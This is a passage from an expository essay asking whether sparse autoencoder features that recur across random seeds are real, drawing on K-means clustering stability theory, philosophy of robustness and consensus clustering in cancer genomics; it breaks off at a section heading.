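# Whether agreement across random seeds shows that learned features are real

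## Learned features, random seeds and three meanings of "real"

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside neural networks to learn how the networks compute their outputs. Much of this work relies on features, which are patterns in a network's internal state that correspond to something a person can often describe, such as a percent sign or a refusal to answer. Nobody writes these features into the network, so researchers extract them afterwards with a second algorithm. That algorithm starts from random numbers, and rerunning it with different ones often returns a partly different set of features. Researchers therefore often treat a feature that reappears in many reruns as more likely to be real than one that appears only once. Whether they are right depends on what the reruns have in common and on what "real" means.

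### Activations and features

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the network computes an activation vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. In the smallest version of the model, the list has 768 numbers, so the space has 768 dimensions. Early interpretability research looked at one of these numbers, or neurons, at a time, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using a direction in the space for each feature and letting the directions overlap a little. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. They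 are equally cautious about assuming that single directions are the right units, since some known representations are curved or occupy several dimensions.

Researchers also use the word "feature" for different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) counts individual neurons, linear directions and circuit components among its meanings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) separates the vehicle (the internal component that carries information) from the content (what the information is about). Researchers comparing reruns nearly always compare vehicles. They measure whether two vectors point the same way, which doesn't establish what either vector represents.

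### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rebuilds activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a list z of non-negative numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ of the original vector:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

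Here σ is a function that sets many entries to zero, and the W and b terms are the weights and biases that training adjusts. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, the SAE's basic unit. A latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to how strongly it fires. Together, the decoder vectors form the SAE's dictionary, which usually has many more vectors than the activation space has dimensions. For example, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026).

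Training lowers a loss, a measure of how badly the SAE is doing. The loss includes the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the activation and its copy. Training must also keep the number of active latents small. The older method adds an L1 penalty, λ‖z‖₁, which is the sum of the entries of z times a constant λ. Small activations combined with long decoder vectors would reduce this penalty without reducing the number of active latents, so researchers usually fix every decoder vector at length one. The L1 penalty also shrinks the activations of latents that should fire strongly. A TopK SAE avoids this by keeping the k largest entries of z and setting the rest to zero. Later variants include BatchTopK, which limits the total number of active latents across a whole batch of activations, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.

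In a toy example, a TopK SAE with k = 1 receives a two-dimensional activation, h = (2.9, 4.2). The SAE has three latents: a horizontal one with decoder vector (1, 0), a vertical one with (0, 1) and a diagonal one with (0.6, 0.8). Its encoder vectors equal its decoder vectors, and its biases are zero. The encoder computes 2.9 for the horizontal latent, 4.2 for the vertical one, and 0.6 × 2.9 + 0.8 × 4.2 = 5.1 for the diagonal one. Because k = 1, the SAE keeps only the largest value, 5.1, and the decoder returns 5.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.06, 4.08). The squared error is 0.16² + 0.12² = 0.04.

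The horizontal and vertical latents together could rebuild this activation exactly, as 2.9 × (1, 0) + 4.2 × (0, 1), but that takes two active latents. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.1, the diagonal latent also has the lower total loss, at 0.04 + 0.51 = 0.55 against 0 + 0.71 for the exact pair. The choice between the two descriptions therefore depends on the sparsity requirement that the researcher builds into every run, because the activation alone does not show which is correct.

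Some researchers look for groups instead of directions. A clustering algorithm such as K-means sorts activation vectors into a preset number of groups so that each vector lies close to the centre of its own group, and each group counts as one clustered feature. Researchers can sort latents the same way. K-means also starts from randomly chosen centres.

### How researchers compare two runs

The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run. In an SAE, these include the starting weights and sometimes the order of the data. The starting weights matter because the loss has many local optima, solutions that no small adjustment improves, and two runs can end in different ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, gave every run the same data in the same order, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, so the runs within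 each study differ only in their starting weights.

Latents have no natural order. If one shuffles the latents of an SAE, moving each encoder vector together with its decoder vector, the SAE computes exactly the same function as before, although its weights now look quite different on paper. Before anyone can measure how similar two dictionaries are, they have to decide which latent to compare with which. (Clusters pose the same problem, since their numbering is arbitrary; there one can ask which pairs of activations share a group in both runs.)

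The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In nearest-neighbour matching, each latent of run A takes the most similar latent of run B as its partner, and several latents may take the same one. In one-to-one matching, every latent gets a partner of its own, and a procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose two runs have three latents each, with these cosine similarities:

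| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B2, so all three latents have a close partner. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A3 with B2, which leaves A2 with B3 at a similarity of only 0.30. The two rules can disagree in this way when one run uses two latents for what the other covers with one, but in practice they rarely do. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced nearest-neighbour with one-to-one matching, the two sets of matched latents overlapped almost completely (their intersection was 0.978 of their union). Paulo and Belrose also found that the choice made little difference.

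A pair counts as a match when its similarity passes a threshold, often 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. That is a loose standard for calling two directions the same, but unrelated directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost never that close. Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule, counting a latent as "shared" only if its encoder and decoder vectors both match it to the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on each. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder vectors, so their rule can pair two latents that add the same direction to the reconstruction but fire on different inputs.

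The matches can be used to score a whole dictionary or a single latent. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which is the average absolute cosine similarity over the best one-to-one matching. In the table it is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.30) / 3, or about 0.72. This average doesn't show how much the similarities vary. Three latents that each matched a partner at 0.72 would score about the same as this dictionary, which has two latents with near-copies and one with no close counterpart.

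Gerasimov and colleagues score each latent separately. They train N + 1 SAEs, choose one as the anchor, and count how many of the other N runs contain a match for each of its latents. Dividing that count by N estimates the latent's reappearance probability, which is the chance that a new run with another seed will contain a match. In their main experiment, N is 95. They call a latent stable if the estimate is at least 0.95, which here means a match in 91 or more of the other runs, and unstable if it is at most 0.05, which means a match in four or fewer. The probability applies to a fixed training setup in which only the seed changes, and the same direction can have a different probability with another dictionary size or sparsity level.

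### Three things "real" can mean

The weakest claim is that a feature reflects a regularity in the activation data. It means that the activations cluster together or vary along the feature's direction, and that a fresh sample from the same network and the same kind of text would show the same pattern. It leaves open the source of the regularity, which might be something the network learned, a quirk of the text, or a geometric property that the architecture would produce even without training.

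A stronger claim is that the feature is a direction that generated the data. This assumes that each activation arose as a sparse sum, h = D\*z\* + ε, where D\* is a fixed dictionary of true features, z\* holds their strengths and ε is noise. The features are identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine D\* up to reordering and rescaling. With synthetic data, the researcher chooses D\* and can check a learned dictionary against it. Nobody has such a dictionary for a language model, and the sparse sum may only approximate what the network does.

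For anyone auditing a model for dangerous behaviour, the most important claim is that the network uses the feature as a variable in its computation. This is a causal claim, so testing it means intervening on the feature. Barez and colleagues name three checks: whether removing the feature removes the corresponding concept from the model's responses (necessity), whether activating it alone produces the behaviour (sufficiency), and whether its effects are limited to that concept (specificity).

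One of these claims can be true while another is false. A layer's activations might record a token's position in the sentence with perfect regularity, and that regularity would be real even if no later layer used the information. In synthetic data, a direction can have generated every activation even though there is no network to use it. A network can also compute with a variable that no single direction captures, such as the day of the week, represented as a circle in two dimensions. An SAE may then split the circle into several latents, none of which is the variable itself.

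### The inference in both directions

People who rely on seed stability infer that a latent is real if it recurs, that it is not real if it doesn't, or both. The strength of each inference depends on how often real features recur and how often spurious ones do. Suppose real features find a match in a new run 90% of the time and spurious ones 10% of the time. A match then multiplies the odds that the latent is real by nine, and the lack of one divides them by nine. But if the spurious latents come from something that every run shares, and also recur 90% of the time, a match is no evidence either way. The negative inference is weak when real features often fail to recur. If they recur only 40% of the time, perhaps because a dictionary has room for only some of them, a missing match still leaves the odds at about 60% of what they were, even when spurious latents almost never recur.

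Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency across training runs as a standard measure, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Their reasons are practical. Projects reuse each other's dictionaries, and it is hard to build on an experiment that steers a model with one latent if that latent disappears in the next training run. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, TopK SAEs trained on the same data must learn the same dictionary up to order and scale. Yet they write that "Consistency is not a substitute for faithfulness", where faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network does. In their view, a highly consistent dictionary can still yield explanations that are plausible but wrong.

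Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of latents were shared between two seeds in the largest model they tested. Some researchers had hoped that SAEs would list all of a model's features and so let them verify, for example, that a model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose point out that this hope presupposes a single objective decomposition for the SAE to find. They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a complete list of the features the model uses. This conclusion applies to the dictionary as a whole and does not discredit every unshared latent, since they also found that many unshared latents had good explanations. In their survey, Barez and colleagues similarly advise researchers to report stability across seeds and to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

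The most favourable verdict on stability is in the abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (ICML 2026), which supports cross-seed stability as "a practical faithfulness filter and null check" for interpretability work. A null check tests whether there is anything in the activations to find, which concerns regularities in the data. A faithfulness filter goes further and sorts latents by whether they reflect what the network does. Yet Gerasimov and colleagues conclude the full paper by arguing that unstable features are "not merely failed or noisy latents", which is hard to reconcile with a filter that would discard them.

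### Why agreement counts as evidence, and when

Scientists trusted repeated detection long before anyone trained an SAE. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, the philosopher of science William Wimsatt (1981) explains why. He calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring it. If each of m ways has a probability p of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the probability that all of them are wrong is p^m. Three independent methods that each fail 20% of the time all fail together in 0.8% of cases. In *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, Wimsatt (1994) makes robustness his criterion for treating something as real, but insists that the chance of error never reaches zero.

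The multiplication holds only if the methods can fail independently, which they could not in Wimsatt's best example. In the 1970s the biologist M. J. Wade reviewed twelve mathematical models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favour some groups of organisms over others. Nearly all the models implied that the effect would seldom matter in nature, but Wade's own experiments with flour beetles showed a strong effect. He went back to the models and found five common but unrealistic assumptions, each of which worked against group selection. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made them all. Biologists with different sympathies had built the models, and their agreement had looked like strong evidence. Wimsatt calls such agreement illusory robustness. His other example is the intelligence test. Designers chose questions for new tests partly by their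 agreement with older tests, so the later agreement between the tests confirmed very little.

Reruns with new seeds share much more than Wade's models did. They have the same activations, architecture and loss, and in the studies above even the same order of data. A small extension of Wimsatt's formula accounts for this. Let s be the chance that something common to all runs produces a spurious latent in every one of them, and let q be the chance that a single run otherwise produces it by accident. The probability that all m runs contain the latent is then s + (1 − s)qᵐ. With s = 0.05 and q = 0.2, this is 24% for one run, just under 6% for three and 5% for ten. Adding seeds soon makes accidental agreement negligible, but it can't reduce the 5% chance of a spurious latent caused by what the runs share.

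Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, discusses a current debate about whether statistical independence is the right way to describe the variety that such arguments require. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach holds instead that a new method helps when it rules out a competing explanation of the earlier results. On his account, too, a new seed has definite but narrow value, because it can rule out only the explanation that the latent came from one lucky set of starting weights.

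The bacterial mesosome shows what a wider change of method can reveal. Microbiologists once took this structure, seen under the electron microscope, for a new kind of organelle. It appeared under several ways of preparing the cells, but its size and number varied with the preparation in ways that made no sense for part of a living cell. Biologists now mostly regard it as damage caused by the preparation. Wimsatt recounts that the evidence against it came from varying the technique; a laboratory that kept repeating one preparation could have continued to find mesosomes.

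Psychologists call a test reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, define reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with a continuum between the two. One of their examples is a 1937 experiment that measured hunger and thirst in animals with an activity wheel. Repeated measurements of the same drive correlated at 0.83 for hunger and 0.92 for thirst, which is good reliability. But the hunger scores also correlated with the thirst scores at 0.87, so both largely reflected the use of the wheel rather than the specific drive. Retraining an SAE with a new seed is close to the reliability end. Changing the architecture or the training data brings the comparison closer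 to validity, and intervening on the network itself brings it closer still.

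## K-means with the wrong number of clusters

Long before anyone retrained an SAE, statisticians judged clusters by whether they reappeared. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues, 2020) traces the practice back to 1973. In the 2000s, theorists began to prove what such agreement does and doesn't imply, mostly for K-means, which is simple enough to analyse exactly. They found that a clustering can be perfectly repeatable and still have the wrong number of clusters.

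A K-means run starts with K centres at random positions and repeats two steps. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the mean of its points. The run ends when no point changes its centre. Neither step can raise the objective, which is the average squared distance from a point to its nearest centre:

Q(c₁, …, c_K) = (1/n) Σᵢ minₖ ‖xᵢ − cₖ‖²

Because no step increases the objective, a run can stop in a local optimum. The objective is also no use for choosing K, because its lowest value falls as K grows and reaches zero when every point has its own centre.

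### Choosing K by stability

Many researchers choose the K that gives the most repeatable result. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, illustrates this with four clusters arranged in a square. With K = 2, an algorithm might divide the square horizontally on one sample and vertically on the next. With K = 5, it has to split one of the four clusters, and which one can change from sample to sample. Only K = 4 gives the same answer each time.

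In practice the researcher has a single data set and makes altered copies of it, for example by drawing subsamples or adding noise. For each K, they cluster all the copies and measure how much the results differ. The size of the alteration is hard to choose, because a large one can destroy the clusters and a tiny one makes every K look stable.

The usual measure in the theory is the minimal matching distance. It is the fraction of points whose labels differ between two clusterings C and C′, after renumbering the clusters of C′ in whichever way π gives the best agreement:

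d(C, C′) = min_π (1/n) Σᵢ 1[C(xᵢ) ≠ π(C′(xᵢ))]

This is the counterpart for clusters of one-to-one matching for latents. The instability of K-means is the expected distance between its results on two independent samples S and S′, each of n points:

Instab(K, n) = E[d(C_K(S), C_K(S′))]

To compare clusterings of different samples, one assigns the points of each sample to the nearest centres from the other.

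Instability tends to grow with K even when the data contain no clusters, so several methods divide it by a null baseline. Von Luxburg reports that, in her experience, dividing by the baseline often made no difference, and that nobody had compared the methods thoroughly.

### The unique-minimum theorem

In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál studied how instability changes as the sample grows, assuming an algorithm that always reaches the lowest value of the objective on its sample. They proved that instability goes to zero if the objective, computed on the whole distribution, has a unique global minimum, but not if it has several and a symmetry of the data maps each one to another.

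*Stability of k-Means Clustering* (Ben-David, Pál and Simon, 2007) proved that, when the data can take only finitely many values, K-means with a perfect optimiser is stable if and only if the best clustering is unique. This confirmed, for such data, an earlier conjecture that several minima are enough for instability even without symmetry. The condition for stability is the same whether or not K is the right number of clusters.

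To prove stability, suppose C\* is the unique best clustering, so that any clustering with nearly the lowest cost must be nearly identical to C\*. With enough data, costs on the sample are close to costs on the whole distribution. The algorithm therefore returns a clustering within a small distance η of C\*, except with a small probability δ. Two such clusterings are within 2η of each other, by the triangle inequality, and the expected distance between them is at most 2(η + δ). Both η and δ shrink towards zero as the sample grows. The proof holds even if C\* is not a sensible description of the data.

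For the other direction, suppose two different clusterings C and D tie for the lowest k-means objective. A random sample contains slightly too many points in some places and too few in others, which gives C or D a slightly lower objective on that sample. Ben-David, Pál and Simon show that arbitrarily small deviations from the true proportions can favour either one. The deviations shrink roughly as 1/√n as the sample size n grows, but by the central limit theorem their directions stay just as varied. At least two of the tied clusterings therefore each have the lowest objective on the sample with a probability that does not vanish as n grows.

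Three tight clumps, each with a third of the data, lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 5, and a researcher runs K-means with K = 2. If the algorithm joins the clumps at 0 and 1, their shared centre is at 0.5 and the mean squared distance to the nearest centre is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0) / 3, or about 0.17. If it joins the clumps at 1 and 5, their shared centre is at 3 and the mean is (0 + 4 + 4) / 3, or about 2.67. The first split is the unique minimum, so a perfect optimiser returns it on every reasonably large sample. An auditor who trusted this agreement would treat the clumps at 0 and 1 as a single feature, and more samples would increase the auditor's confidence.

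Moving the third clump from 5 to 2 creates a tie, because joining the middle clump to either neighbour now gives a mean squared error of 0.17. Chance differences in clump size then determine the split. In a sample with 104 points at 0, 100 at 1 and 96 at 2, joining the left pair gives an error of 0.170 and joining the right pair gives 0.163, so k-means joins the right pair. Another sample could just as easily lead to joining the left pair. Two samples give different splits about half the time, and those splits differ in where they put the middle third of the data. The instability is therefore about 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, however large the samples are.

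K = 2 is equally wrong in both arrangements, which differ only in symmetry. If the third clump is at 2.1, the k-means objective is 0.17 for one grouping and 0.20 for the other, and the instability disappears again with enough data.

The same thing happens when K is too large. Ben-David and colleagues spread the data evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, and set K = 3. Splitting the left interval gives the same K-means error as splitting the right one, so K-means is unstable. If one interval holds slightly more data than the other, the only optimal solution is to split the one with more data, and K-means is stable even though K is wrong.

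K-means can also be unstable at the right K and stable at a wrong one. In an example from the 2007 paper, half the points lie in a wide interval and half in an interval of half that width. For a certain choice of widths, dividing the data at the gap gives the same value of the k-means objective as placing the boundary inside the wide interval. K = 2 is then unstable, while K = 3 has a unique minimum, with the wide interval cut in half. A researcher who chose the most stable K would choose 3.

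Exact ties are rare in real data, so with enough data a perfect optimiser would be stable for almost any K. It is stable for every K even on a uniform interval, which has no clusters. The 2006 paper concludes that stability picks the right number of clusters only in exceptional cases.

### How quickly instability shrinks

This conclusion was hard to reconcile with practice, where the method often seemed to work. In 2007, Ben-David and colleagues suggested that the theorem might leave something out because it describes infinitely large samples. They speculated that the method might stop working in practice as samples grew.

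Shamir and Tishby, in *Cluster Stability for Finite Samples* (2007), predicted the opposite. They argued that even if instability goes to zero for every K, it may do so at different rates. They analysed three Gaussians (bell-shaped clusters) with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −μ, 0 and μ and holding two-thirds, one-sixth and one-sixth of the data. If μ = 8 and n is large, their bounds put the instability at no less than 0.019/√n for K = 2, no more than 0.0004/√n for K = 3, and no less than 0.4/√n for K = 4. All three bounds shrink to zero as n grows, but K = 3 remains at least about 50 times as stable as K = 2 and 1,000 times as stable as K = 4. In simulations with up to about four million points, the method did not fail more often on larger samples.

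In a second paper, *Model Selection and Stability in k-means Clustering* (2008), Shamir and Tishby extended the argument to K-means on a broad class of distributions. They multiplied the distance between two clusterings by √n and proved that, when the minimum is unique, this rescaled instability converges to a distribution that depends on K, so one can still compare values of K on very large samples. Their theorem is about identifying the most stable K, and they stress that it doesn't show that this K is good in any other sense.

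One of their simulations has three separate Gaussians, with one farther from the other two than they are from each other. K = 2 is the most stable choice, ahead of K = 3. They don't consider this unreasonable, since the data have a hierarchy and two groups is a fair description of its top level. But it is the wrong answer for someone looking for the finest distinctions in the data. For much the same reason, rescaling does not help with the clumps at 0, 1 and 5.

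They also prove that no fixed sample size is large enough for every distribution. For any given size, there is a distribution on which K-means with K = 3 eventually becomes stable, but at some sample size larger than that, two clusterings still have at least a one in three chance of disagreeing about more than a quarter of all pairs of points.

### Boundaries in dense regions

When the best clustering is unique, the remaining instability comes from points near the boundaries between clusters. A new sample moves the centres slightly, which moves the boundaries, so some points switch clusters. Their share of the data is roughly the density at the boundary times the distance the boundary moves. For example, a boundary that moves by 0.01 switches 0.4% of the points if it runs through the middle of a single Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, where the density is 0.4, but only 0.001% if it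 runs through a gap where the density is 0.001.

Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) turned this idea into a bound. If the boundaries on a sample stay within a distance γ of their ideal position with probability at least 1 − δ, the instability is at most 2δ plus the share of the data in a tube of width γ around the ideal boundaries. High instability therefore means that a lot of data lies near a boundary. This explains why K-means tends to be unstable when K is too large, since at least one boundary has to cut through a real cluster, and stable when K is too small, since the boundaries can still run through the gaps.

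The converse, that stable boundaries run through gaps in the data, would be more useful to someone who wants to trust stable clusters. But Ben-David and von Luxburg found counterexamples, in which sampling moves the centres parallel to the boundary. The boundary then slides along itself, so few points change sides even though the data there are dense. Von Luxburg considers these cases artificial and expects the converse to hold for most natural data, but nobody had proved this for any suitable class of distributions when she wrote.

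### Where the centres start

All of these results assume a perfect optimiser. In practice, K-means can end in a local optimum that depends on where the centres start. In *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg (2009) studied this effect by treating the data as unlimited, so that the random starting positions were the only source of variation. Their analysis is the closest in this literature to retraining an SAE with a new seed.

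K-means centres rarely move from one well-separated cluster to another. If every cluster has at least one centre at the start, the result depends on how many centres each cluster received. With the right K, each cluster then has exactly one centre, so every run produces the same clustering. With too many centres, some cluster gets an extra one, and different starts put it in different clusters.

They proved this for two Gaussians on a line, one holding a fifth of the data and the other four-fifths. With K = 2, a separation of seven standard deviations was enough to prove stability, provided one centre started near each mean. With K = 3, they used a separation of 14.5 standard deviations and assumed the extra centre was equally likely to start near either mean. The algorithm then splits one Gaussian in about half of the runs and the other in the rest.

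With two equal Gaussians and three clusters, k-means splits one Gaussian into two clusters, each holding a quarter of the data, and leaves the other Gaussian whole. When two runs split different Gaussians, the best matching pairs one left quarter with the left half and one right quarter with the right half. The remaining two quarters share no points, so the runs agree on only half of the data. Two runs split different Gaussians half the time, so the expected instability is about 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

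If the Gaussians are equal, the two solutions tie exactly, so even a perfect optimiser would be unstable. The Gaussians in the proof are unequal, which breaks the tie. If each has variance σ², the K-means objective is about 0.49σ² when the larger one is split and about 0.87σ² when the smaller one is. A perfect optimiser would therefore always split the larger one and be stable even though K is wrong. Ordinary K-means still ends up in both solutions, and its instability is again about 1/4. Here, instability reveals that K is too large only because the algorithm optimises imperfectly.

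The instability in this example correctly indicates that something is wrong with the clustering as a whole, but it doesn't show which clusters to reject. K-means leaves each Gaussian intact in only half of the runs, so both real clusters have a reappearance probability of about 0.5. An auditor who kept only clusters that appear in at least 95% of runs would discard both.

Von Luxburg uses these results to answer the negative theorem she co-authored in 2006. She now regards the finding that almost any K is stable as an artefact of assuming a perfect optimiser. Her example has three clusters, two of them closer to each other than to the third. With K = 2, a perfect optimiser is stable on this data, but real K-means is not.

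Whether this happens depends on the distances between the three clumps. Suppose K = 2 and the two centres start in two different clumps, with each pair of clumps equally likely. When the clumps are at 0, 1 and 5, all three starts lead to the same split. A start at 0 and 1 first groups the clumps at 1 and 5 around a centre at 3, but the clump at 1 is closer to the centre at 0 and joins it in the next step. When the third clump is at 2.5 instead, the same start groups the clumps at 1 and 2.5 around a centre at 1.75. The clump at 1 is closer to that centre than to the one at 0, so the run ends there, although its K-means objective of 0.38 is more than twice the minimum. A third of the runs end in this worse split, so two runs differ with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. When they differ, they disagree only on the clump at 1, which holds a third of the points, so the instability is 4/9 × 1/3,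 or about 0.15.

| Clump positions | Cost of joining left and middle | Cost of joining middle and right | Perfect optimiser, new samples | Real K-means, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 5 | 0.17 | 2.67 | stable | stable |
| 0, 1, 2.5 | 0.17 | 0.38 | stable | unstable |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.17 | 0.17 | unstable | unstable |

Von Luxburg's reply works when K is too large but not when it is too small. She accepts that nothing general follows when K is too small, and gives another example with three Gaussians in a plane. K-means with K = 2 is quite stable when the Gaussians have equal weights, but unstable when one of them holds 60% of the data. She is cautiously optimistic overall. Results tend to be unstable when K is too large and stable when it is right, but they can be either when it is too small. Instability is therefore a useful warning of too many clusters, but a stable result may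 still have too few.

### Jittering and jumping

Von Luxburg separates two effects that a single instability score combines. Jittering is the small movement of boundaries within one solution, and it comes mainly from new samples. Jumping is a switch from one solution to another, and it comes mainly from new starting positions. (New samples can also cause jumping when two solutions tie, as with the clumps at 0, 1 and 2.)

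Rerunning with a new seed on the same data tests only for jumping between local optima. The SAE studies by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues do this, so agreement between their runs doesn't show that a new sample of text would lead to the same latents. Even the weakest claim that a feature is real includes that. Testing it would require changing the data as well, and ideally measuring the effect of each change separately.

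Researchers disagree about which effect matters more. Von Luxburg suspects that jumping does, because two different local optima usually differ on more points than two slightly shifted versions of the same one. Mourer and colleagues reply that jumping rarely happens when people use K-means carefully, by spreading out the starting centres with k-means++, running the algorithm many times, and keeping the result with the smallest total squared distance from points to their centres. In their experiments, jumping was rare even when K was too large.

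Both views can be right, because they describe different ways of using the algorithm. Keeping the best of many runs brings K-means closer to the perfect optimiser of the 2006 theorem, which is stable for almost any K. The seeds then agree because the search is thorough, so their agreement is weaker evidence about whether K is right.

Without jumping, and with plenty of data, resampling also changes very little. Mourer and colleagues therefore add random noise to the data, which makes the boundaries jitter. They also check whether K is too small. They define a good clustering as one that is stable as a whole and contains no cluster that can be divided in a stable way. Their stability difference criterion (Stadion) takes the stability of the whole clustering and subtracts the average stability of partitions inside the clusters, weighted by cluster size.

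For the clumps at 0, 1 and 5, suppose that a perfectly stable clustering scores 1, that splitting a single clump in two gets a lower score, s, and that the criterion tries only two-way splits inside each cluster. With K = 2, the whole clustering scores 1. The cluster that joins the clumps at 0 and 1 holds two-thirds of the data and splits stably into those clumps, so the criterion is 1 − (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × s) = (1 − s)/3. With K = 3, the whole clustering also scores 1, but every cluster is a single clump, so the criterion is 1 − s, three times as high. The method therefore picks the right K even though both clusterings are perfectly stable.

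This depends on the amount of noise. Strong noise merges the clumps at 0 and 1, and K = 2 becomes the better answer. Mourer and colleagues acknowledge that the noise level implicitly defines what counts as a cluster. They try to avoid choosing one arbitrary level by calculating the criterion over a range of noise levels, up to the point where the data no longer seem to contain any clusters.

### From clusters to dictionaries

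The most general part of this theory is the proof that a unique minimum leads to stability. It needs a loss with a single best solution, enough data, and a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The same reasoning therefore applies to an SAE. If only one dictionary minimises the loss, up to reordering, a perfect optimiser would return it in every run, whether or not its size and sparsity suit the network. An SAE with too few latents might then merge the same two features every time, just as K-means merges the clumps at 0 and 1. (Whether a dictionary problem has a unique solution is a separate question, which theorists have answered for some idealised cases.)

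Real SAEs do not behave like perfect optimisers, and the unshared latents in Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries are a form of jumping. The K-means theory does not support concluding from this that the dictionaries have too many latents. Bubeck and colleagues' proof relies on centres staying within well-separated clusters on a line. K-means also describes each point with one centre, whereas an SAE adds up several latents that can overlap. Von Luxburg considers it an open question whether similar results hold for very different randomised algorithms.

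The number of clusters is another obstacle. Von Luxburg limits the practical conclusions to data with around ten clusters, rather than a hundred, and to values of K of similar size. SAE dictionaries have thousands of latents. One reason for the limit is that with many clusters, a single misplaced boundary adds almost nothing to the total instability, and other influences can outweigh it.

The other reason is that the centres must start in the right places. If K centres start at random points drawn from K equal clusters, the probability that each cluster gets exactly one is K!/Kᴷ. That is 50% for two clusters, 22% for three and 0.04% for ten. Bubeck and colleagues therefore draw extra candidate centres, remove those with few points, and select centres that are far apart. Von Luxburg notes that even this method becomes more likely to fail as the number of clusters grows. K-means with thousands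 of centres could be unstable even at the right K, because some clusters start with no centre and others with two.

The theory also assumes that the data form compact groups around centres. If a cluster is long or curved, K-means can only cover it with several small pieces, and von Luxburg thinks it then matters little whether there are five or seven. If activations lie evenly around a circle, as in an idealised representation of the days of the week, the best clustering divides the circle into K equal arcs, which can start anywhere. Two perfectly optimised runs on large independent samples would place their arcs differently and disagree, on average, about a quarter of the points. This is as much instability as in the example of the two Gaussians with K = 3, but changing K would not remove it, and the circle is present in every sample.

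## Stability checks in cancer genomics

Since the early 2000s, cancer researchers have sorted tumours into groups by which genes are active in them. A typical data set records the activity of a thousand or more genes in up to a few hundred tumours. Each group of tumours may be a subtype with its own causes and best treatment. Nobody knows the subtypes in advance, so researchers often trust a grouping because it keeps reappearing when they repeat the analysis.

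### Consensus clustering

Monti, Tamayo and colleagues (2003), in *Consensus Clustering*, turned this idea into a procedure that the field still uses. They draw a random 80% of the tumours, cluster them into K groups, and repeat this up to 500 times. For each pair of tumours i and j, they then calculate a consensus index:

M(i, j) = (runs that put i and j in the same cluster) / (runs that include both)

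Any two tumours appear together in about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the subsamples, or 320 out of 500. If the algorithm groups them together in 304 of those, their index is 0.95. The consensus matrix is the table of indices for every pair. When every run agrees, it contains only zeros and ones, and sorting the tumours by cluster arranges the ones in solid blocks along the diagonal. The matrix can also summarise runs that differ only in their random starting point, so it can be used to check stability across seeds.

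To choose K, Monti and colleagues plot the share of pairs whose index is at or below each value from 0 to 1. They measure the area under this curve and look for the largest K that still increases it substantially. Suppose the data have three equal, well-separated clusters. With K = 2, the algorithm merges two of them, and the area is 4/9. With K = 3, the area is 2/3, an increase of 50%. With K = 4, the algorithm has to cut one cluster in half, and the area rises by only 8%, so the method picks K = 3.

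But the area under such a curve equals one minus the average index, and that average depends on cluster sizes whether or not the runs agree about which samples belong together. If an algorithm cuts structureless data into K equal parts, the area is about 1 − 1/K. It grows by 33% from K = 2 to K = 3, by 13% from K = 3 to K = 4, and by 7% from K = 4 to K = 5. The area therefore levels off at around three or four clusters even when the data contain none.

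Monti and colleagues tested their method on two data sets without clusters, each with 60 samples and 600 independent features, and correctly concluded that K = 1. They had to inspect the curves by eye, because the area score cannot be used to choose between one cluster and two. Their tests on real tumours were easier than they look, because before clustering they kept only the genes that best separated the known classes, so that those classes would dominate the data.

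### Stable clusters in data without groups

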